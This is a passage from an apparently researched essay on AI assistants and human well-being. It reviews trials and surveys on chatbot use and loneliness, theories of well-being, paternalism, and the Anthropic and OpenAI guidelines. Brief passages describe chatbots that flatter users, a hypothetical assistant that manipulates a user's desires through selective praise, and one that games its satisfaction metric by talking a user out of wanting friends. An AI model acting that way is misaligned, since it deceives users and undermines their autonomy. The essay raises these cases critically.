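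People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. These comparisons adjust for how long people chatted each day. Because the voices led people to chat for longer, the adjustment partly undoes the randomisation, which makes the results less trustworthy than a simple comparison of the groups.

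People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on it, but the trial didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a person whose best friend moved away in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues say holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

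Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, got a better comparison by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop for either two weeks or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services during that time. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks rather than for company.

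People who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, a small change that would move someone from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw other people in person more often and felt better supported, and they worked about as many hours as before. Their mood and overall well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. By then they also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, although neither difference had been significant when the ban ended.

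Some participants said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. If a night nurse asks an assistant for a recipe instead of ringing her sister, she may get a better recipe but miss a conversation that would have done her more good. A benchmark that scored only the recipe would count this as a success.

This is the best evidence so far that everyday use of AI can reduce people's contact with others, but it isn't conclusive. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up AI for two weeks may expect to become more sociable. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the one-day group got less than $6. In the two-week group, 86 per cent finished the study, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they corrected for this difference. They had planned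 the trial to detect effects of 0.3, but the effect they found was a third of that size, so it needs a second trial to confirm it.

### Support for mental health

Trials of AI designed to support mental health have found some benefits. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared short chatbot conversations about emotional topics with about a minute of journaling on each topic, and reports that the conversations made people happier at the time. The hobby group in the British trial also felt better right after talking to a chatbot, but the improvement disappeared within three weeks.

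*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a longer randomised trial of preventive support for students at several institutions. Students with the AI support became slightly less lonely than the others and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging (standardised effects of −0.03 and 0.04). Their resilience also increased, and they did better on some positive feelings, such as calm. Few students would notice such small effects on loneliness and belonging, but they could be worthwhile if the support is cheap and reaches a whole campus. The trial doesn't show whether such a system can treat someone who is already depressed.

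### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) covers a wider range of goods than the other studies, but it is observational. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships, and the company matched their answers with records of how they used Claude.

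*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that how much people used the Claude chatbot, measured in minutes, days and conversations, had almost no relationship to any of the four scores. How deliberately they used AI was more closely related, and people who said they used it by choice rather than habit scored higher on all four.

| Score | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of variation |
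|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capabilities | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

These figures don't show that advising people to use AI more deliberately would help them. A nurse with plenty of friends can call one of them when she is bored, so she may open a chatbot only when she needs it. In that case, good relationships lead to deliberate use rather than result from it. Age could also produce a correlation like this. The average score for deliberate use was 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 and 4.50 among those over 65, and the Global Flourishing Study found that older people tend to report better lives.

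The questions also overlap. Someone who says that she chooses carefully when to use AI will probably also say that she knows her own mind. Others may give high ratings to everything. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, Anthropic tried to correct for this habit. After the correction, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but those with capabilities and life satisfaction weakened. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning half of a group of users to decide what they want before they open the chatbot.

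The lack of a relationship between loneliness and time spent using AI is equally hard to interpret. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness about as much for light users as for heavy ones. If AI makes both groups slightly lonelier by the same amount, comparing them will not reveal the effect.

The survey covered only Anthropic's customers, so it may have missed people who thought Claude was bad for them and cancelled before March. Only 28 per cent of those who answered in March answered again in September. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, criticised Anthropic for writing its own questions instead of using established scales. Anthropic also benefits if people believe that how much they use AI doesn't matter.

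Still, Anthropic published an unwelcome result. The average rating of capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 over the six months, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. One in four of these young users reported that a skill of theirs had declined because of AI, but only 7 per cent of users aged 45 and over did.

凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), another Chinese report, says that AI shouldn't be blamed, because people who increased their use of Claude didn't feel less capable. That conclusion is premature because everyone in the study used Claude. If better models made all of them feel less skilled, changes in individual use might not show it. September is also when many young people start a course or a job, which can make anyone feel less capable. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have needed a similar group of people who didn't use AI.

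Anthropic has also let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations with its models. This is a useful check on the company's account of how people use Claude, but conversations alone can't show how users' lives went afterwards.

### Which goods the studies measured

The table compares the outcomes in the four largest studies with goods on philosophers' lists. All the outcomes are self-reported.

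| Good | Luettgau | Fang | Zhao | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feeling | Mood | — | Mood | Only within life satisfaction |
| Health | Sleep, symptoms, anxiety, depression | — | — | — |
| Close relationships | Social well-being | Loneliness, socialising | Loneliness, support, people seen | Rating of relationships |
| Achievement | Feelings about work | — | Feeling competent | Feeling capable |
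| Knowledge | — | — | — | Sense of learning, self-knowledge |
| Directing one's own life | — | Dependence on the chatbot | Feeling in control | Relying on one's own judgement |
| Beauty and art | — | — | — | — |

The studies measure mood and loneliness fairly well. They measure achievement and knowledge only through people's opinions of themselves, and none measures art separately. Some people in the British hobby group may have started painting again. An objective-list theorist who counts art would call that a benefit, but the questionnaires would record it only if it changed how the person felt.

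On friendship, the researchers asked participants how lonely they were, how many people they saw and whether they felt supported. Zhao and colleagues also asked how satisfied they were with their social interactions. Kagan's deceived businessman could get excellent scores on all of these questions, as he could on VanderWeele's relationship questions. Researchers could learn more about the quality of a friendship by also asking the friend, or by checking a year later whether the two had helped each other through anything difficult.

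In 535 interviews conducted by Anthropic, users described 1,221 changes, of which 66 per cent were new or improved skills and 9 per cent were skills that had got worse. But 69 per cent of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI. Someone who has built an app with Claude has probably achieved something, though she may not have learned to program. Anthropic didn't test users without AI, which would have shown what they had learned.

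None of these studies lasted long enough to measure goods that take years to develop. Researchers can count shared dinners in a two-week trial, but they can't tell whether any led to a lasting friendship. Early results can also mislead. A beginner on the violin may spend her first months frustrated even though she is improving, and a student whose assistant writes his essays may feel very capable until he has to take an exam.

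Even within a few weeks, the results depended on when people were asked how they felt. In the British trial, discussing a problem at first made people feel worse than chatting about hobbies did, but this difference was gone three weeks later. A system that learned from same-day scores would have learned to steer people away from discussing their problems.

### What a system would need in order to learn from outcomes

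Suppose an assistant could find out how its users were doing a year after it advised them. It would still need a comparison group to tell whether its advice had helped. For a suggestion such as joining a choir, it could estimate

effect = (average outcome of people who got the suggestion) − (average outcome of similar people who didn't)

If chance decides who gets the suggestion to join a choir, comparing those who get it with those who don't gives a fair estimate of its effect. The comparison should include everyone who got the suggestion, whether or not they joined, because people who take advice often differ from those who don't. To have a good chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each group, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1, like the one on loneliness when people gave up AI, needs about 1,600 people in each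 group, and an effect of 0.04 needs about 10,000.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find enough participants for a large trial. But the average result may not apply to a shy nurse who works nights, and learning what helps people like her would require thousands of them. For quick, reversible outcomes, the assistant could experiment with her alone, for example by alternating two bedtimes for several weeks and comparing how well she slept. It couldn't test the effect of a close friendship this way, because she can't switch back and forth between having a close friend and not having one.

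Long follow-up is difficult for a company because it normally loses track of people who stop using its product. If an assistant helps a nurse make friends at a choir, she may stop using it, and the company's records would then count her as a lost customer even though the assistant helped her. Researchers need to contact everyone who started the study, including those who stopped using the assistant.

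Users also have to agree to take part in such studies. Luettgau and colleagues got written consent, warned people to treat the advice with caution and told them where to find support. A company that gave half of its lonely users worse advice to see what happened would be experimenting on their friendships without permission. Asking for consent makes the results less representative, since some people will refuse. Zhao and colleagues, for example, could study only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Consent is worth this drawback, and researchers can report how the volunteers differ from other users.

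The hardest requirement for a trial of AI help is an outcome measure that the assistant can't raise merely by pleasing the user. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tend to side with people who ask for personal advice, even when they describe harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). People often like such responses. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining people's own judgement, and The Decoder reports that the people affected at first rated those conversations positively.

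Counting how many people follow the advice wouldn't solve this problem. In an exploratory analysis of the British trial, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, but an assistant could learn to give plausible reasons as well as compliments.

Better outcome measures depend less on what the user thinks of the assistant. A teacher can test a student without AI help, and a friend can say whether the nurse has been in touch. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a trial in which people using a nutrition chatbot logged their meals every day for seven weeks. They could still leave out some foods, but a food diary is harder to improve with flattery than a satisfaction rating is. Once a system learns from any of these measures, it may find ways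 to raise them without helping anyone, so researchers should keep some measures out of training and use them only to check the results.

Researchers at the University of Toronto and Purdue University are working on some of these problems in Florea AI, a three-year project with $3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*, project leaders Karina Vold, Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay want to design conversational AI that is good for people over the long term and develop ways to measure its psychological effects. They call the result "virtue-centred AI", which commits them to counting virtue as part of flourishing, though philosophers dispute whether it belongs on the list.

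At the project's workshop in July 2026, participants discussed a paper proposing that users should be able to switch on a mode designed for longer-term outcomes, such as sustained progress, less regret and better self-understanding. Letting people choose the mode partly addresses the problem of consent. But comparing those who switch it on with those who don't would be misleading, because people who want to improve their lives are more likely to choose it. Researchers could instead offer it to a random half of the people who ask for it and give it to the rest later. They would need to interpret changes in regret with particular care, because an assistant could reduce regret by helping people make better decisions or by persuading them that their bad ones were fine.

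## People who do not want what is on the list

An assistant that could measure the effects of its advice perfectly would still meet people who don't want what it suggests. Suppose a woman has lived alone in the hills for twenty years. She is content, with good health, a garden and plenty of books, and she knows what she gave up. A neighbour's invitation to Sunday lunch doesn't appeal to her at all. Nearly every objective list includes friendship, so a list theorist seems committed to saying that she would be better off with friends.

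### The alienation objection

Many people find it hard to accept that something can be good for a person who does not want it. The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known explanation of why when he wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail in any way to engage him. On this view, if friendship is good for a particular hermit, something in her should respond to it. Fletcher quotes the remark and thinks this is the best reason to hold a desire theory.

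The objection is clearly right about some lists. Fletcher imagines one whose only items are living in a certain kind of community, filling a certain social role and doing a certain kind of work. A cobbler who had all three and loathed them would count as doing very well. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates seems to hold such a view of the workers, and it is not a believable account of what is good for them.

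But nothing in the cobbler's supposed good appeals to him, whereas the hermit loves most of her life. Railton's words could mean that some part of a person's good must appeal to her, or that every part must. The cobbler's case supports only the weaker claim, and a critic needs the stronger one to show that friendship isn't good for the hermit.

Depression casts doubt on the stronger claim. A severely depressed woman may feel nothing when her sister sits with her every evening, yet her sister's love still seems good for her. Railton can reply that he meant what would attract a person if she were rational and aware of the facts, and the depressed woman would presumably care about her sister if she were well. By the same test, the hermit's lack of interest today does little to settle whether company would be good for her, since she may have forgotten what good company is like.

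A lot then depends on what counts as rational. If nobody can be fully rational and indifferent to friends, friendship passes Railton's test for everyone, and the objection no longer threatens it. Otherwise, the hermit may be fully rational, and the objection still applies to her.

### Four replies

Fletcher replies that something can be good for a person even if she has no favourable attitude towards it. But the goods on his list are ones she can have only if she has certain attitudes. Friendship requires affection, so a neighbour who turned up every Sunday against the hermit's wishes would not become her friend by visiting. A helper who followed Fletcher could pass on the invitation but wouldn't count a full diary as progress.

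Fletcher's view deals well with goods that people try to force on others, but it is less convincing about goods that a person acquires and regrets. Suppose the hermit grows fond of the postman and resents her fondness, because she was proud of needing nobody. On his view the friendship is still good for her, just as hedonists think pleasure is good for an ascetic who does not want it. The attitudes Fletcher relies on may also be directed at something other than the good itself. If a lawyer wins a case, Fletcher can call the win an achievement because the lawyer was aiming at it, but the lawyer may have stopped caring about winning months before the verdict.

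Most hybrid theories require both that a good be worth having and that the person want or enjoy it. Shelly Kagan, for example, has explored the idea that well-being consists in enjoying the good. On such a view, the hermit would not benefit from friends she would never appreciate. A helper should find out whether she might come to appreciate them, perhaps by asking how she felt about company in the past, and should drop the subject if not. If the theory requires her to want friends beforehand, inviting her to lunch is pointless, but if enjoying them afterwards is enough, one lunch could be worth trying.

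Knowledge separates these views more sharply than friendship does, because anyone who has a friend already likes somebody. A man might pick up a good deal of geology from documentaries his wife watches and not care about any of it. Finnis, who lists knowledge, would say it is good for him, while a hybrid theorist, who requires that he also care about it, would say it isn't.

In *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, Van Weelden (2017) objects that requiring both conditions is too strict, because either one often seems to be enough. He proposes that a thing is good in itself for a person if and only if she cares about it "sufficiently and in the right way", or it has the right kind of value independently of her attitudes, or both. He argues that a person can make something good for her by caring about it, and that some things are more worth caring about than others. He thinks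 earlier theories leave out one of these points.

The table compares this view with a plain objective list and with a hybrid that requires both conditions, on the assumption that friendship is worth having and counting grass isn't. It leaves out any pleasure that either brings.

| Case | Worth having in itself? | Does she care about it? | Plain objective list | Hybrid requiring both | Van Weelden's hybrid |
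|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends, for the lonely nurse | Yes | Yes | Good for her | Good for her | Good for her |
| Friends, for the hermit | Yes | No | Good for her | Not good for her | Good for her |
| Counting grass, for the mathematician who loves it | No | Yes | Not good for her | Not good for her | Good for her |

Van Weelden can explain why the grass-counter's life may be going better than it looks. But he doesn't answer Railton's objection, since on his view friendship is still good for the hermit even if it would not move her. He also inherits some of the problems of desire theory. For example, he needs the words "in the right way" to rule out Parfit's drug, which creates a strong desire every morning and then satisfies it.

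A helper who accepted Van Weelden's view would have to weigh friendship against solitude, because the hermit loves her solitude and so it is good for her too. If a weekly lunch added 2 units of value to her life through friendship and removed 3 through lost solitude, she would be right to refuse, even though friendship is good for her. The helper might look for a form of friendship that takes away less of her solitude, such as exchanging letters with another gardener.

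The last reply is to accept that unwanted goods still benefit people. A list theorist who accepts this can still agree that the hermit has a very good life and say only that it lacks something. People say the same of a colour-blind man who has never minded missing the autumn leaves. But he would probably enjoy the colours if he could see them, so his case only weakly supports the claim that something could benefit the hermit even if it would never please her. On this view, a helper could honestly tell her that she may be missing something, but it would need a separate argument before doing anything more.

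In practice, all four replies allow a helper to make one honest offer and accept a refusal, but they differ on what the refusal shows. A well-informed refusal is strong evidence that the person had little to gain if a good must be appreciated to benefit someone. If people can benefit from goods they don't want, the refusal may show only that the person has the right to say no.

### What is good for her and what others may do

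As Fletcher points out, the fact that something would be good for you doesn't entitle other people to foist it on you, whichever theory of well-being is true. Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good, and an argument for treating the hermit this way would need at least four premises:

1. Friends would make her better off.
2. The helper has good enough evidence of this.
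3. Interfering would bring her friends at an acceptable cost to her.
4. It is permissible to interfere with an adult's choices about her own life whenever this would leave her better off.

An objective list supports only the first premise, and only partly, because it doesn't show that friendship would be worth what the hermit gave up for it. The second premise is weak because most of the evidence consists of averages, and she is far from average. The third fails for friendship because nobody can force affection, though it might hold for taking away a smoker's cigarettes.

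John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, rejected the fourth premise in *On Liberty*, where he argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him. Another hedonist could accept the premise and secretly give the hermit a harmless drug to make her even more cheerful. Whether someone is a paternalist therefore depends much more on whether she accepts the fourth premise than on her theory of well-being.

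Still, objective lists make paternalism easier to argue for than the simplest desire theory does. If the hermit's good consisted in getting what she actually wants, overriding her would usually make her worse off, and the fourth premise would seldom apply. Objective-list theories, like hedonism and informed-desire theories, allow that what she wants may not be good for her.

Putting autonomy on the list, as Rice and Reichlin do, changes the calculation. Interfering with the hermit would then destroy part of the well-being it was meant to increase. If b is the benefit of interfering and a is the autonomy she loses, the net gain is

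b − a

With a = 3, interfering makes her worse off if b = 2 but better off if b = 5, so autonomy makes paternalism harder to justify without ruling it out. An adviser who wanted to maximise autonomy might even hide a gambler's bank card this month so that he has more choices for the rest of the year.

To rule such things out, a helper has to treat autonomy as a limit as well as a good. It would first discard every option the person hasn't agreed to, however high its total, and then compare the rest. Few people think the limit is absolute. Mill allowed seizing a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. This exception doesn't cover the hermit, because she knows what she is turning down.

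### Changing what people want

People who are coerced can still object. If a social worker moved the hermit into a shared house, she would still want her hills and could say so. Suppose instead that she uses an assistant for gardening advice, and it brings up loneliness whenever she sounds low and praises her whenever she mentions the neighbour. After a year she wants company, finds some and is glad of it. On every theory in the table, her friends would now be good for her. But her approval can't show that the assistant treated her properly, because the assistant produced it.

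The same method also works in the other direction. The night nurse has no friends but wants some. An assistant rewarded for satisfying her desires could help her find friends, or it could talk her out of wanting them. If six of her ten desires are satisfied, her rate of satisfaction is 60 per cent. Getting rid of the other four would raise it to 100 per cent without improving anything in her life. Desire theorists can avoid concluding that she is better off, for example by counting the desires she had before the assistant interfered. A list theorist can explain more simply that her life is no better because she still has no friends.

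One of the strongest reasons to want an objective list is that its standard stays the same when people's desires change. Unfortunately, this also gives an assistant a reason to try to persuade the hermit to want what is on the list.

Avoiding all influence is neither possible nor desirable. Even an adviser who never mentions choirs affects what people end up wanting, and a good teacher may get a bored boy to love Schubert. The means of influence are easier to judge. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. They allow evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. They consider it a warning sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects that she would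 be upset to find out.

The gardening assistant fails this test, while one that said "I think you might enjoy the lunch, and here is why" would pass. The test is harder to apply after the influence has worked, because a person whose desires have changed may no longer be upset. Before trying to influence her, an assistant should therefore ask how she would react given her current desires.

Even honest influence can be a problem when one system talks to millions of people. Askell and Carlsmith recognise that Claude could have an outsized effect on society by nudging people towards its own views. Most people in the British trial of personal advice said they followed the advice. A neighbour who thinks everybody needs friends will persuade a few people over a lifetime, but an assistant with the same opinion could make solitary lives rarer across a whole country without deceiving anyone.

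### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to consider five things about a user: what she is asking for, the goal behind her request, any standards she hasn't mentioned, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her well-being. Well-being includes her long-term flourishing, and Claude should care about it "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

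The constitution doesn't commit Claude to a theory of well-being, but parts of it fit different theories. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who only wants a piece of code doesn't have to take a programming lesson. That is close to an informed-desire theory. They also want Claude to draw on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone. For example, they consider fostering isolation corrosive, and see encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth as real care. Connection and growth look much more like items on an objective list.

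For most users these two standards agree. If the nurse leaned on Claude for emotional support, Claude could give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to, and she would probably endorse this. But the hermit endorses her solitude on reflection, so encouraging connection would go against what she has decided. Another passage says that when someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. Living alone with a garden is much safer, so Claude should presumably help with the vegetables and not bring up her social life unless she does.

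Askell and Carlsmith list autonomy separately from well-being among the values Claude has to weigh. A user's right to choose therefore has weight beyond what it contributes to her flourishing, although it isn't an absolute limit.

Askell argues that people in different cultures share some ethics despite their disagreements. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), her examples include disliking manipulation and liking it when others look out for us without being paternalistic. Rozenshtein, writing for Lawfare in January 2026, replied that the constitution's values are distinctively Western because they treat the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern.

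This criticism applies more to autonomy as a good than to autonomy as a limit. An assistant that counted independence as part of everyone's flourishing might push a woman to leave her parents' house when she would rather stay and look after them. One that let her decide could help her stay. But letting her decide is also an individualist rule, and a family that expects to make such decisions together may object.

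### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies less on the model's own view of what is good for people. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as this is safe and feasible. It gives the most authority to a few fixed rules, followed by instructions from OpenAI, then from developers who build on its models, then from users. Below these are guidelines that a user can override without mentioning them. OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

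OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want its models to independently pursue its goal of benefiting humanity. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a huge scale. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first raising questions about whether the business is ethical. Similarly, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes helping users "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda.

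In practice, the hermit would notice little difference between this and a desire theory, since a model would help her with whatever she asked and wouldn't suggest that she make friends. But the reason is a view about who has the authority to decide, which someone can hold alongside any theory of well-being. OpenAI also needs some idea of what is good for people, because it says it intends to optimise responses for the benefit of users, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If the hermit chats to ChatGPT for five hours a day and wants to, only a standard other than her wants at the time could show that some of those hours don't benefit her, and OpenAI doesn't give one there.

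OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. This exception is sensible, and it relies on a view of what young people need that doesn't depend on what they ask for.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, and the ImpactBench conversations include failures by both.

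### Positive Alignment

Researchers had raised these questions before either company published its current guidance. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024), a report from Google DeepMind, has a chapter on well-being. It leaves open which understanding of well-being assistants should use, what data could serve as a proxy for it, and how much users' preferences should count.

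In *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues proposed a more definite programme. The group of sixteen includes people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that most alignment work aims to prevent harm, and that a system could satisfy every safety rule and still do little to help anyone live well. They compare this with twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness before many psychologists began to study what makes a life good. Positive alignment would add systems that actively support flourishing in a "user-authored" way, meaning that people decide what the system should help them pursue.

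Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theory: hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism. They decline to choose among them because they think the elements support one another. A person who develops virtues can achieve worthwhile goals, which satisfies her desires and makes her happy. This is often true, and then an assistant doesn't need to choose either. The hermit is an exception, because she is happier alone and wants to be, while most lists include friendship.

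For such cases they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act in line with her deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her. They compare consented guidance to hiring a lawyer or a doctor, who guides the client with expert knowledge but leaves the final decision to her. If the hermit asked for help to read more philosophy, the assistant could press her about her reading but not about the neighbour.

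Consent is less clear when a person disagrees with her earlier self. Suppose the nurse asks her assistant in January to push her to see people, and one Thursday in March she tells it to leave her alone. Laukkonen and colleagues want models to resist a user's short-term preferences, when needed, if these conflict with her stated long-term goals. Reminding her of what she said in January seems fine. Refusing to help her find something to watch would go too far, and she may have changed her mind since. Laukkonen and colleagues list when a system may constrain someone for the sake of her long-term flourishing as a question that still needs an answer.

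They also suggest quick measures that might predict long-term flourishing, including whether a user's desires shift from impulsive ones to ones she holds on reflection. An assistant could produce that shift by helping her think, or by teaching her to repeat its opinions as if they were her considered values. A better sign, also on their list, is whether she becomes able to do a task without the assistant.

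### Whether users' choice replaces the list

Letting users choose the goal could mean that whatever the hermit chooses is good for her because she chose it, which would replace the objective list with a kind of desire theory. It could also mean that she decides whether an assistant should promote friendship, even if friendship is good for her whatever she chooses. The list might then still be correct, and her choice would only limit how others act on it.

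The two readings differ on whether a user can choose badly. Laukkonen and colleagues say that people routinely misjudge what will make them better off, and that one can reject paternalism without having to satisfy every preference. Their view fits the second reading, as does the constitution, under which Claude may express concern about a decision it should still respect. OpenAI's rules are compatible with either reading.

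An assistant that gives users the final say still needs a list to decide what to suggest to someone who has no idea what she wants, and what to do by default when she hasn't chosen a goal. Designers also decide which goals to offer. If they offer fitness, productivity and social life but nothing like contemplation, the hermit has very little say over her goals. She would have more if she could add her own goal and see why the designers had recommended the others.

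Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to shape these systems, partly so that a few companies don't set the values for everyone. They contrast this with China, where the law requires generative AI to reflect the Communist Party's core socialist values. In one of their examples, a representative sample of about a thousand people helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's models. That is a fairer way to choose defaults than leaving them to engineers, but a representative group will contain very few hermits. Sen wanted public discussion to settle a society's priorities, and it may be the best way to decide what an assistant should suggest to strangers, but it doesn't give people who like company the right to decide how someone who prefers solitude spends her time.
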